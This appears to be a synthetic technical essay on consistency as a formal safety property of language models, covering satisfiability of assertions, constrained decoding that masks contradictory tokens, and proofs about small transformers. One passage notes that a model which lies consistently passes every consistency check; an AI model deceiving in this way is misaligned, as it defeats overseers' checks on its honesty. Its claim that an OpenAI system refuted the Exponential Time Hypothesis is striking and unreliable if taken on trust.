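# Consistency as a Safety Property of Language Models: Never Asserting Statements That Cannot All Be True

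## What it means for a language model never to contradict itself

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and it contradicts itself when it asserts statements that cannot all be true. Suppose a model writes that Ada is taller than Ben, later that Ben is taller than Cal, and later still that Cal is taller than Ada. Any two of these statements could be true together, but all three cannot, whatever the three people's heights.

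A model writes such text one token at a time. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and a modern model has a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The software around it draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the draw yields a special token that marks the end. Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, a method for verifying what language models can output, write the probability of a whole sequence of tokens t₁ … tₙ after a prompt p as a product:

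μ(t₁ … tₙ) = P(t₁ | p) · P(t₂ | p t₁) · … · P(tₙ | p t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

No step in this loop compares the new sentence with the old ones. Earlier text affects the probabilities, very strongly in a good model, but the sentence that makes the claims about height contradictory still has some probability of being generated.

### Stating the requirement

An *assertion* is a statement that the model puts forward as true in its own voice. Quotations, suppositions, questions and fiction do not count, and neither does anything the user writes. It is hard to decide which sentences of ordinary prose qualify. A *contradictory set* is a set of statements that cannot all be true together, even if any smaller selection of them could be. *Background facts* are what we take as given when testing whether a set is contradictory. For example, "Ada is taller than Ben", "Ben is taller than Cal" and "Cal is taller than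 Ada" form a contradictory set given two background facts. The first is that "taller than" is transitive, so Ada must be taller than Cal if the first two statements are true. The second is that nobody is taller than themselves. If we replace "is taller than" with "beat at tennis", all three statements can be true.

A *transcript* is the full text of one conversation or one generated document. Write T(M) for the set of transcripts that a model M can produce, A(τ) for the assertions that M makes in transcript τ, and B for the background facts. Then M never contradicts itself if and only if

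for every τ in T(M), the set A(τ) ∪ B is satisfiable,

which means that at least one possible state of the world makes every member of the set true.

The condition applies to whole sets of statements, which matters because researchers often define consistency over pairs. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) begins from the requirement that no two statements of a system contradict each other. The height example meets that requirement. Checking triples would catch it but would miss a circle of four people, and in general, checking k − 1 or fewer claims at a time cannot detect a circle of k claims. *LogiConBench* (2026), a benchmark for logical reasoning, defines consistency over a set of statements of any size, which is the definition needed here. For ordering claims, a search for cycles tests the whole set at once.

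### A safety property within one transcript

In computer science, "safety" has a technical meaning that predates its use in AI. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties one might want to prove about a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. His example of a safety property was partial correctness, which means that if a program starts with correct input and stops, its output is correct, so a program that runs forever also has this property.

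Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, stated the idea formally. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states σ, repeating the last state if the program stops, and a property P as a set of such sequences. P is a safety property if

for every σ outside P, there is an i such that no continuation of the first i states of σ lies in P.

So every violation happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can undo it. In the height example, that point is the token that completes "Cal is taller than Ada". In first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", the compactness theorem guarantees that if infinitely many assertions cannot all be true, some finite number of them already cannot all be true. Real transcripts are finite in any case.

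This argument relies on two conventions. The first is that whether a sentence counts as an assertion is settled once the sentence is complete. Otherwise, a model could write three pages and then remove any contradiction in them by adding that all of it was dialogue from a novel. The second is that retracting an assertion does not undo it. A(τ) contains everything the model has asserted, so a claim about Cal stays in it even after the model says "I was wrong about Cal." A weaker rule would count only assertions the model has not withdrawn, and require these to be satisfiable together at every moment. That is still a safety property, and it lets a model change its mind as long as it withdraws the old claim before making the new one. An even weaker rule would test only the claims that have not been withdrawn by the end of the transcript. A violation could then be detected only at the end token,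 just as a failure of partial correctness can be detected only when the program stops.

Classifying consistency as a safety property also gives us a way to prove it. Lamport proved safety with invariants, formulas that are true at the start and that no step of the program can make false. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), he adds that any safety property can take this form if one gives the program some extra variables. For consistency, the natural invariant is that the assertions so far, together with the background facts, are satisfiable. An empty transcript meets this condition if the background facts are themselves consistent, and the proof then has to show that no token the model can emit breaks it. Suresh and colleagues apply the same method to token sequences. They require a decidable test on every prefix, one that an algorithm can always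 complete, and once a prefix fails, all its extensions fail. Ordering claims have such a test, but no algorithm can decide satisfiability in every case for first-order logic in general, so extending the method from heights to arbitrary prose requires more than extra computing time.

### Across separate conversations

If two users ask a model whether a certain mushroom is edible, it might tell one yes and the other no. One of these answers is false, but the model still satisfies the formal requirement because neither transcript contains a contradiction.

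No condition on single transcripts can exclude this, because whether one transcript is acceptable depends on what the other contains. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, developed the theory of such requirements for computer security, where one often has to compare runs to find out whether a secret influences what an outsider sees. A hyperproperty, or *property across runs*, is a set of sets of runs, and it specifies which whole systems are acceptable. They call a requirement k-safety if at most k runs are always enough to expose a violation. Catching "p" in one conversation and "not p" in another takes two runs. If the three height claims fall in three conversations, exposing the contradiction takes three runs, since any two of the claims are compatible.

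Clarkson and Schneider give a similar example, in which a system splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it, and must never output all k over the course of its runs. For a fixed k this is k-safety, and they prove that it reduces to an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. If k has no upper limit, no fixed number of copies is enough. Similarly, if claims about the order of n people form a cycle, n conversations are always enough to expose one, because a shortest cycle visits nobody twice. No fixed number of conversations is enough if the number of people is unlimited.

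A monitor (a program that reads a model's output as it appears and blocks violations) cannot enforce consistency across conversations if it sees only one of them. It would need a shared record of what the model has told everybody. The background facts also need dates, since "the reigning champion is Cal" may be true in May and false in June.

### Three readings of "never"

Taken strictly, "never" means that a contradictory transcript has probability zero. Plain sampling cannot deliver this. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, set out the common rules for turning a model's scores into a choice of token. In the usual one, softmax sampling, a token v with score s(v) gets the probability

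q(v) = exp(s(v)/τ) / Σᵤ exp(s(u)/τ)

where τ is the temperature, a positive number that controls how random the draw is. An exponential is never zero. With three tokens that score 3, 2 and 0, an example from the same work, a temperature of 1 gives about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. Since a product of positive numbers is positive, every finite string has some probability, and that includes every contradiction. Training can make the number minute, and a computer may even round it to zero, but neither is a proof.

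A token has exactly zero probability of being sampled if it is removed beforehand. Top-k sampling keeps only the k best-scoring tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens up to a total probability of p. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson and Koller, 2023) proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has non-zero probability in the true distribution of text, which the model approximates. This doesn't prevent contradictions, because people contradict themselves in writing, so a token that completes a contradiction can be reasonably likely in the true distribution. Preventing them requires *constrained decoding*, which removes forbidden tokens before sampling, using a list computed from the assertions already in the transcript.

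A weaker reading takes "never" to mean never under greedy decoding, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token. Each prompt then has exactly one transcript, and the model passes if none of these contains a contradiction. A model with zero probability of contradicting itself under softmax sampling also passes, because sampling could produce the greedy transcript. But a model that passes could still contradict itself often when sampled, because a token that completes a contradiction could have a probability of 49% at every point where it matters and never be picked by greedy decoding. This reading also assumes one transcript per prompt, which deployed systems do not reliably produce. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, commercial interfaces return varying outputs even at temperature zero, the setting that should mean greedy decoding. The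 post, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, attributes this to varying server load, which changes how many requests the server processes in one batch. The resulting numerical differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

Under the remaining reading, the probability of a contradictory transcript must stay below some ε. BEAVER computes bounds of this kind for one prompt at a time. It keeps a tree of partial outputs that have passed the test so far, repeatedly extends the most likely unfinished one, and discards any continuation that fails. The total probability of the finished outputs in the tree is a lower bound on the probability of an output that passes, and adding the probability of the unfinished ones gives an upper bound. Suppose that, after the first two height claims, 90% of the probability lies on finished outputs in which Ada is taller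 than Cal, 6% on "Cal is taller than Ada", and 4% on branches that BEAVER has not explored. The probability of a consistent output is then between 90% and 94%, and the probability of a contradiction is between 6% and 10%. These bounds are guaranteed, whereas sampling outputs gives only an estimate.

Suresh and colleagues tested this method on 12 open-weight models, looking for leaked email addresses, insecure code, stereotypes and toxic language. For the last three, it found 2.5 to 3.3 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method that used ten times as much computation. They did not test for contradiction, the outputs were at most 48 tokens long, and the method needs the model's full token probabilities, which companies seldom publish. To go beyond single prompts, they drew 50 adversarial openings at random for one privacy prompt and certified 29 of them as risky for one model, which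 puts the true share between 43% and 72% with 95% confidence. This estimate describes typical prompts from one distribution and does not cover a user who searches for the worst prompt. Even with ε at one in a million, a service that handles a billion conversations may still produce a thousand contradictions.

### Contradiction and truth

A contradiction shows that at least one statement is false, even if nobody knows which. Provided the background facts hold, we can tell that at least one of the three claims about Ada, Ben and Cal is false without measuring any of them. Contradictions also give a minimum number of errors. If a hundred users ask the same yes-or-no question and the model tells sixty of them yes and forty no, at least forty of the answers are wrong, whichever answer is right. If a transcript contains m contradictory sets of statements, and no two sets share a statement, at least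 m of its statements are false. Consistency interests people who work on AI safety because they can check it even on questions where no human supervisor knows the answer.

Passing the test proves far less than failing it. Each of the three height claims can be true or false, which makes eight combinations. If no two people are equally tall, two of these are contradictory because they rank the people in a circle, and the other six match the six possible orders of height. All six are consistent, but only one is correct. For ten people, there are 3,628,800 consistent orders, and still only one is correct. A model that picks a false order and sticks to it passes every consistency check, whether it is mistaken or lying. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) also note in their survey, *Consistency in Language Models*, that a model can be internally consistent and factually incorrect.

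Listing every consistent way to assign true and false to a handful of statements is harder for language models than it looks. On a *LogiConBench* task that requires this, GPT-5 did best of 14 models available in 2025, but it got the complete list right only about 34% of the time. The leading models scored above 95% on older consistency benchmarks. Such tests measure whether a model can judge statements it is given, not whether its own assertions are consistent with each other.

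A model that emits only the end token, or replies "I cannot say" to everything, also meets the requirement, because, as Alpern and Schneider point out, a safety property can never require that something happens at some time. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The liveness property to add here would be something like "the model eventually answers each question it is able to answer". Any claim that a model is consistent should come with the share of questions it answered.

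### Other uses of the word

Novikova and colleagues found no agreed definition of consistency in research from 2019 to 2025. They sort the existing definitions into a logical group and an informal group, and list semantic and factual consistency separately. The logical group contains negational, symmetric, transitive and additive consistency, four types they take from Jang and colleagues. The types overlap to different degrees with the formal requirement that a model never assert statements that cannot all be true.

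| Type | What it requires | Does a failure produce a contradictory set? |
|---|---|---|
| Negational | Opposite verdicts on p and "not p" | Yes, if the model asserts both |
| Symmetric | The same output when two inputs swap places | Only for symmetric relations; for "taller than" the answer ought to reverse |
| Transitive | If X implies Y and Y implies Z, then X implies Z | Yes, if the model denies the last step |
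| Semantic | The same decision on inputs with the same meaning | Only if the two answers exclude each other |
| Factual | Agreement with a source document or the known facts | Not by itself, since the clash is with something outside the model's assertions |
| Moral and norm | Compatible values, and the same norms in similar situations | Only if the model asserts those values or norms |

Semantic consistency is the kind most easily confused with freedom from contradiction. Chen and colleagues, following Elazar and colleagues, formally define a self-consistent model as one that gives equivalent answers to equivalent prompts, although they open with a remark about contradictory statements. A model can meet this definition and still assert the whole circle of heights, as long as its answers to the three questions stay the same however they are worded. A model can also fail to meet it without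 contradicting itself, by answering "a musician" to one wording of a question and "a pianist" to another.

"Self-consistency" is also the name of a decoding method that samples several answers to one question and returns the most common. Ji and colleagues list it among the techniques that draw many samples from a model. Voting may well improve accuracy, but it does not prevent contradictions and can create them. Suppose three samples rank the friends from tallest to shortest as Ada–Ben–Cal, Ben–Cal–Ada and Cal–Ada–Ben. Each ranking is consistent, but a majority vote on each pair makes Ada taller than Ben, Ben taller than Cal, and Cal taller than Ada, each by two votes to one.

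## A generator that makes only ordering claims

The simplest generator for which we can guarantee consistency writes only sentences of the form "X is taller than Y", where X and Y are names from a fixed list. Its vocabulary has one token for each name, one for "is taller than", and an end token. Every sentence it writes is an assertion. The only background facts are that "taller than" is transitive and that nobody is taller than themselves. A small addition to the sampling software makes the probability that this generator contradicts itself exactly zero, and the case is simple enough that we can also calculate what we lose by guaranteeing consistency.

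### Claims as arrows

A graph can represent the claims, with a dot for each person and an arrow from X to Y for each claim "X is taller than Y". A cycle is a route along the arrows that returns to its starting point. The claims can all be true exactly when the graph has no cycle.

Suppose first that there is a cycle from X₁ to X₂, and so on to Xₖ, then back to X₁. Transitivity gives "X₁ is taller than X₁", which contradicts the second background fact, so the claims cannot all be true.

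Now suppose there is no cycle. Then somebody has no incoming arrow. If everybody had one, we could walk backwards along the arrows forever. Because the list of people is finite, we would eventually revisit somebody, which would make a cycle. We give the person with no incoming arrow the greatest height, delete their dot and its arrows, and repeat with the people who remain, using smaller heights each time. If an arrow runs from X to Y, Y has an incoming arrow until we delete X, so we delete X first and X gets the greater height. At the end everybody has a height and every claim is true.

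This proof is also an algorithm. *A New Approach to Incremental Cycle Detection and Related Problems* (Bender, Gilbert and colleagues, 2011) lists repeated deletion as one of two standard tests for cycles whose running time is proportional to the number of arrows. The other is depth-first search, which follows arrows as far as they go and finds a cycle when it reaches a point already on its current route.

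The argument does not carry over to relations that are not transitive, such as "beat at tennis".

### What a check of pairs misses

Removing any one claim from a cycle of k claims about k different people leaves a chain, and ranking the people in the order of the chain makes all the remaining claims true. The same ranking works if more claims are removed, so every smaller selection from the cycle is consistent.

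When k is two, the cycle consists of "Ada is taller than Ben" and "Ben is taller than Ada", and comparing claims two at a time finds the contradiction. When k is three or more, any two of the claims can both be true, so even a perfectly accurate pairwise check cannot find the contradiction.

Larger cycles are easier to find if the generator has compared every pair of people, because any cycle then implies a cycle of three. To see why, take a shortest cycle and suppose it has four or more people, beginning with Ada above Ben and Ben above Cal. The generator has also compared Ada with Cal. If it put Cal above Ada, these three form a cycle. If it put Ada above Cal, we can skip Ben. Either way we get a shorter cycle, which is a contradiction. Checking every triple of people is therefore enough when every pair has been compared, but ordinary text rarely compares every pair.

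### How errors turn into cycles

A generator that answers the three comparisons among three people by tossing a coin produces a cycle in two of the eight possible outcomes, or 25% of the time. For n people there are n(n − 1)/2 comparisons and n! consistent orders, so the probability that random answers are consistent is n!/2^(n(n−1)/2). This probability is 37.5% for four people and about one in ten million for ten.

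Now suppose that the generator is usually right. The true order is Ada, Ben, Cal, and each comparison is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. A cycle can arise in two ways. Either only the comparison of Ada with Cal is wrong, which has probability e(1 − e)², or that comparison is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability e²(1 − e). The sum is

e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

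At an error rate of 1%, a triple is cyclic with probability 0.99%. Twenty people make 190 comparisons and 1,140 triples, so on average about 11 triples are cyclic, even though fewer than two claims are false, because one false claim can make many triples cyclic. If a false claim reverses two people who have d others between them in the true order, and all the other claims are true, it creates d cyclic triples. For 20 people, d is 6 on average. If the two people are neighbours in the true order, d is 0, so the false claim creates no cycle and only makes the ranking slightly wrong.

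The chance that all 190 answers are right is 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 15%. In another 3% of cases, the answers contain errors but still form a consistent order. The remaining 82% contain at least one cycle. A more accurate generator produces fewer cycles, but getting close to a guarantee requires a very low error rate. For 20 people, the error rate would have to be under nine in a million to bring the expected number of cyclic triples below 0.01. The number of triples grows roughly with the cube of the number of people, so 100 people at a 1% error rate give about 1,600 cyclic triples on average.

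These figures assume independent errors. A generator that stored one number for each person and answered by comparing the numbers would never produce a cycle, even if all the numbers were wrong. Real models do produce cycles. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) turned models' answers into arrows in the same way and found that none of its 12 models was fully consistent.

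### Removing names before the draw

Constrained decoding guarantees consistency without making the generator more accurate. *ChopChop* (2025), a framework for imposing rules on the meaning of a model's output, defines constrained decoding by the invariant that it must always be possible to complete the text so far in a way that satisfies the rule.

For ordering claims, the software needs a table of who leads to whom. Y leads to X if a chain of claims runs from Y to X, and we also count everyone as leading to themselves. If the list has at least two names, the software works as follows.

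1. At the start of a sentence, allow the end token. Allow a name X only if at least one name on the list does not lead to X.
2. After X, allow only "is taller than".
3. After "X is taller than", remove every name that leads to X and allow the rest.
4. When the draw has produced a name Y, record that everybody who leads to X now also leads to everybody Y leads to. Go back to step 1.

At every step, the software uses a process called masking, in which it sets the probabilities of the removed tokens to zero, rescales the others to sum to one, and draws the next token from them.

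Suppose the transcript already has Ada above Ben and Ben above Cal, and there is a fourth person, Dee. If the next sentence begins "Cal is taller than", step 3 removes Ada, Ben and Cal, so the generator has to write "Dee". If Dee were not on the list, no name would be left, so step 1 would already have removed Cal as a possible first name. The generator must have a path to a finished output from every state it can reach. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), which uses constrained decoding to produce well-typed programs, has the same requirement and calls it the prefix property.

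We can prove by induction on the number of sentences that no cycle ever appears. At the start there are no arrows, so there is no cycle. Suppose there is no cycle after some number of sentences, and the next sentence adds an arrow from X to Y. Any new cycle must use this arrow, so the rest of the cycle must be a chain from Y to X. But step 3 removes every Y that leads to X, so no such chain exists and there is still no cycle.

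The generator also never gets stuck. Step 1 removes X only if everybody leads to X. If it removed two different names, each would lead to the other, forming a cycle. So it removes at most one name, and each name it allows has at least one permitted continuation.

The proof does not depend on the model's probabilities, so it holds for any prompt, even if the model is badly trained. However, the software must rescale the probabilities of the permitted tokens, which it cannot do if the computer has rounded them all to zero, so it needs a fallback for that case.

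*ChopChop* calls constrained decoding sound if every string it produces satisfies the rule, and complete if it can produce every string that satisfies the rule. The induction shows that the four steps are sound. They are also complete, because step 1 never removes a name that a consistent transcript needs, and neither does step 3, since no claim in such a transcript closes a cycle.

Most practical systems for constrained decoding enforce a grammar, such as the format of a JSON file. For a fixed list of names, a finite grammar could also express the rule against cycles, but it would need a separate state for every possible table. There are 19 possible tables for three people and about 6.6 trillion for ten. Updating one table as the text grows takes much less computation, and the table for a thousand people has a million entries. Software that only has to detect the first claim that closes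 a cycle can be faster still. Bender and colleagues give an algorithm that handles all the claims about n people in total time proportional to at most n² log n.

A correct method can still have a faulty implementation. Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, formalised a published algorithm in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They found that the published construction could accept the end token in the middle of an unfinished word or symbol. The same mistake in this generator would let a transcript end with "Ada is taller than". They corrected the construction and proved that the new version allows exactly the right tokens, given assumptions about the vocabulary and the grammar. They also had to deal with tokens that do not line up with words. If the list contains both "Ann" and "Anna", the token "Ann" may begin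 either name, and the software must allow it if either name is still possible.

Separate conversations can share the same table, but the software must then finish one claim before starting another. Otherwise it could write "Ada is taller than Ben" in one conversation and "Ben is taller than Ada" in another, because the table permits both until one is recorded.

### What masking does to the probabilities

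Masking prevents contradictions, but it also changes how likely the consistent answers are. Suppose the generator tosses a fair coin to decide whether Ada or Ben is taller, then Ben or Cal, then Ada or Cal. The first two answers have four possible outcomes, each with probability 1/4. If they put Ada above Ben and Ben above Cal, only one answer to the third question remains, so the order Ada–Ben–Cal has probability 1/4. The order Cal–Ben–Ada has probability 1/4 for the same reason. In the other two outcomes, Ben is either the tallest or the shortest and the third question is still open, so the four remaining orders have probability 1/8 each.

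The original generator did not favor any of the six orders. If we let it answer freely and throw away every transcript that contains a cycle, each order has probability 1/6. Masking puts Ben in the middle half the time instead of a third, only because the first two questions were both about him. If they had both been about someone else, that person would be in the middle too often.

The distortion can be much larger than this. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, consider a generator that writes five binary digits at random, under a rule that allows only 00000 and strings that start with 1. The rule permits 17 strings, so 00000 should have probability 1/17. Under masking it has probability 1/2, because the first digit is 0 half the time and every later digit must then be 0 too.

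To remove the distortion, the software would have to multiply the probability of each next token v by the chance that the model, left to itself, would go on to finish without breaking the rule:

corrected probability of v ∝ P(v | text so far) · P(consistent in the end | text so far, v)

In the coin example, suppose the first answer puts Ada above Ben. A free third answer is then consistent half the time if the second answer puts Ben above Cal, and always if it puts Cal above Ben. The corrected probabilities of these two second answers are therefore 1/3 and 2/3, and each of the six orders has probability 1/6.

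*GrammarRL* (2026), which trains models with the mask in place, notes that computing the corrected distribution is generally impractical because it requires the total probability of all valid continuations. This total is hard to compute even when the generator chooses each claim by coin toss. The chance of a consistent ending then depends on how many complete orders are compatible with the claims so far, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for counting those orders exactly.

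Throwing away cyclic transcripts gives the right distribution without any such calculation, but it can take many attempts. Ranking three people by coin tosses takes 4/3 attempts on average, and ranking ten takes about 9.7 million. The generator with 20 people and a 1% error rate takes between five and six. Özgü and colleagues instead trained a small model to estimate the correction from 1,000 free completions per grammar. On grammars for database queries and bit-vector expressions, the output was four to five times closer to the right distribution than with plain masking, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and generation took at most 25% longer. The guarantee still holds with an estimated correction, because the correction only reweights tokens that the mask already allows.

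### False claims that force others

Masking gives earlier claims priority over later ones, however low the model's confidence in them was. Suppose the true order from tallest to shortest is Ada, Ben, Cal, and the generator begins with "Cal is taller than Ada". It then has to make at least one more false claim when it compares Ben with the other two. If it correctly puts Ada above Ben, it has to wrongly put Cal above Ben, and if it correctly puts Ben above Cal, it has to wrongly put Ben above Ada.

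Suppose the generator must answer every comparison, and its first claim reverses two people who have d others between them in the true order. Each of those d people then forces at least one more false claim. With 20 people, a false first claim about a randomly chosen pair forces at least six more on average. If the generator starts by claiming that the shortest person is taller than the tallest, at least 19 of its 190 claims will be false. Without the mask, and with no further errors, it would have made only one false claim, which would have created 18 cyclic triples. Masking replaces each of these triples, which a consistency check could detect, with a false claim that no consistency check can detect.

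Discarding cyclic transcripts has less of this effect. Suppose the generator has a 1% error rate on the three friends again, and we ask about Ada and Cal first, then Ada and Ben, then Ben and Cal. A masked generator produces the order Cal–Ada–Ben with probability 0.99%, because one early mistake followed by one correct answer is enough. If we discard cyclic transcripts instead, that order has probability 0.01%, because the generator has to make two mistakes.

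The generator could limit the damage by first stating the claims it is most confident about. It could also have a token for "I cannot say", which the mask never removes, so that it can abstain instead of giving a forced answer. Or it could withdraw an old claim when a new one conflicts with it, which satisfies the weaker rule that only claims that haven't been withdrawn must be consistent. To add "X is taller than Y", the software must then remove enough arrows to break every chain from Y to X. Standard minimum-cut algorithms find the smallest such set quickly.

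Repairing a finished transcript by removing as few claims as possible is harder. Finding the smallest number of claims whose removal leaves no cycle is the minimum feedback arc set problem. Deciding whether removing a given number of claims is enough is NP-complete. A problem is NP-complete if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and a fast algorithm for solving it would give a fast algorithm for every other problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. "Fast" means that the running time is at most polynomial in the size of the input. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

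### Richer languages and the cost of checking

The mask for ordering claims takes little compute because testing for a cycle is fast. The test gets harder if the generator is allowed a wider range of claims.

| What the generator may say | Example | Cost of testing a set of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering claims | Ada is taller than Ben | Proportional to the number of claims |
| Ties and denials as well | Ben is not taller than Cal | Proportional to the number of claims |
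| "Between" claims | Ben's height is between Ada's and Cal's | NP-complete |
| "And", "or", "not", "if" | If Ada is taller than Ben, Cal is taller than Dee | NP-complete |
| "Everyone", "someone" and other relations | Everyone admires someone taller | Undecidable |

Ties and denials can be represented with weak arrows, which mean "at least as tall as." "Ben is not taller than Cal" becomes a weak arrow from Cal to Ben, and a tie becomes two weak arrows in opposite directions. The claims in a cycle of weak arrows can all be true, because everyone on it can be equally tall. The claims are contradictory exactly when some cycle contains at least one strict arrow, and depth-first search can detect this in linear time too.

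A "between" claim allows two arrangements. If Ben is between Ada and Cal, then either Ada is above Ben and Ben is above Cal, or the reverse, so 50 such claims allow 2⁵⁰ combinations. Checking claims in pairs can again miss a contradiction. Suppose Ben is between Ada and Cal, Cal is between Ben and Dee, and Ada is between Ben and Dee. Any two of these claims are compatible. But the first two put the four people in the order Ada, Ben, Cal, Dee, or its reverse, which leaves Ada at one end and not between Ben and Dee.

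Bodirsky, Bonnet and Semanišinová (2024), in *A Complexity Dichotomy for Temporal Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, consider every kind of claim that can be defined from "less than" in first-order logic, and allow a penalty for each violated claim. They proved that, for any fixed selection of these kinds of claim, deciding whether the total penalty can stay below a given limit is either solvable in polynomial time or NP-complete. With plain ordering claims and a penalty of one per violation, this is the feedback arc set problem again.

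When claims can be combined with "and", "or", "not" and "if", testing their consistency becomes the satisfiability problem of propositional logic (SAT). Ordering claims are easy to encode in it. If there are no ties, each pair of people needs one variable, which is true if the first is taller than the second, and each triple needs two clauses to rule out its two cycles. Ruling out cycles of three is enough because every pair has a variable, so any longer cycle would imply a cycle of three. An ordering of 20 people needs 190 variables and 2,280 clauses. A "between" claim adds two short clauses, and the generator's other claims add clauses of their own.

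Until recently, many researchers believed that SAT takes exponential time even if every clause has at most three parts. This was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm handles n variables and m clauses of bounded length in time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

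The exponent grows more slowly than n, so the running time is less than exponential but more than any polynomial. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists is the P versus NP problem, which is open.

The new algorithm does not speed up consistency checks in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of it will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind practical SAT solvers. These solvers guess values for variables, and when the guesses conflict, they record a new clause that prevents the same conflict from recurring. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and Fortnow notes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the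 Crown* (2026) that P could differ from NP while SAT solvers work well on the problems people care about. A mask that calls a solver before each new claim may therefore be quite usable, although there is no guarantee that every call will finish quickly.

"Everyone" and "someone" add no fundamental difficulty if they refer to a fixed list of names, because "everyone" is then short for a long "and", and "someone" for a long "or". Without a fixed list, the test may have to consider infinitely many people. "Everyone is shorter than someone" is false in every finite group, since a finite group has a tallest member, but it can be true in an infinite one. A program that searched larger and larger finite groups for one that makes the sentence true would never stop. Logicians have other methods that settle such questions for heights alone. If the language also includes relations such as "admires",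 no algorithm gives the right answer for every set of sentences.

A systematic search for a proof will eventually find the contradiction in any contradictory set of first-order sentences, but it may run forever if the set is consistent. A mask that must allow or block a sentence within a second will therefore sometimes have to act before the search has given an answer. If it allows the sentence, it may let a contradiction through. Blocking everything not yet shown to be consistent keeps the guarantee, but also blocks some consistent sentences.

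## Small trained networks: what can be proved and what tests reveal

The mask works with any model, so its proof doesn't depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Without a filter on the output, any guarantee has to come from those weights. Plain sampling gives every string some probability, so it can't guarantee that a network will never assert inconsistent statements. The proofs below therefore concern the network's highest-scoring answer.

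### Proofs from the weights

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved lower bounds on the accuracy of very small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained 151 networks, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had one layer and one attention head, the component that moves information between positions in the input. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

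There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, which is few enough to run each network on all of them. Doing so proves the network's exact accuracy and takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the network works. Mechanistic interpretability tries to provide this by working out which algorithm the weights carry out. In these networks, the attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. Gross and colleagues used this to build 102 proof strategies. Each combines a program that computes a number from the weights with a proof that, for any weights, this number cannot exceed the true accuracy.

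One strategy replaces each input with simpler ones. For the input 5, 9, 60, 12, each simpler input ends in 12, contains 60, and fills the remaining places with numbers from the original, using at most three different numbers in total. If the network is right on all the simpler inputs, it is also right on the original. There are far fewer inputs of this form, so the proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running the network on every input. But it assumes the worst-case order of the numbers, and the accuracy it certifies is lower.

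| Proof strategy | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also use cheaper estimates for two parts of the network | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The main obstacle to better short proofs is "structureless noise". The attention head compares numbers through a product of four matrices. One pattern, which measures the size of a number, accounts for nearly all of that product and is about 600 times as strong as the next pattern. The rest looks random and has little effect on the answers, but a proof has to allow for the worst way the random parts of the four matrices could combine. If the proof bounds each matrix separately, the worst-case error is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the certified accuracy becomes worthless.

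Additional layers make this worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives the error after layer l as at most

εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + (new error in layer l)

where Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. If every K is 3, ten layers can multiply an early error by 59,049. In a real network most errors may cancel, but the proof cannot assume that they do.

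Later work has mostly used these proofs to grade explanations of networks. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound and a shorter proof. Researchers had to write each proof by hand, so *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* proposes generating the proofs from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activity in all layers as a combination of a few features. For a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, this method gave a meaningful bound for a single layer of one type but not for the whole model.

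Such a proof also requires a bound on how far the auxiliary network can deviate from the real one. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) certified such bounds for GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on inputs in which synonyms replace the original words. Retraining one auxiliary network lowered its certified deviation by about 90%. They had to treat each layer separately, because the verification software does not yet scale to the full model.

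### A network that compares pairs

The same approach can in principle rule out cycles. As an illustration, take a network that reads two names, a and b, and outputs a number d(a, b). We count a positive number as the claim "a is taller than b" and a negative number as "b is taller than a". Suppose we can write

d(a, b) = s(a) − s(b) + e(a, b)

where s assigns each person a fixed score and e is the part of the output that the scores do not explain. If

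|e(a, b)| < |s(a) − s(b)| for every pair of different people,

then the error never changes the sign of d, so every claim puts the person with the higher score first. As with the generator that stores one number for each person and compares the numbers, no cycle is possible.

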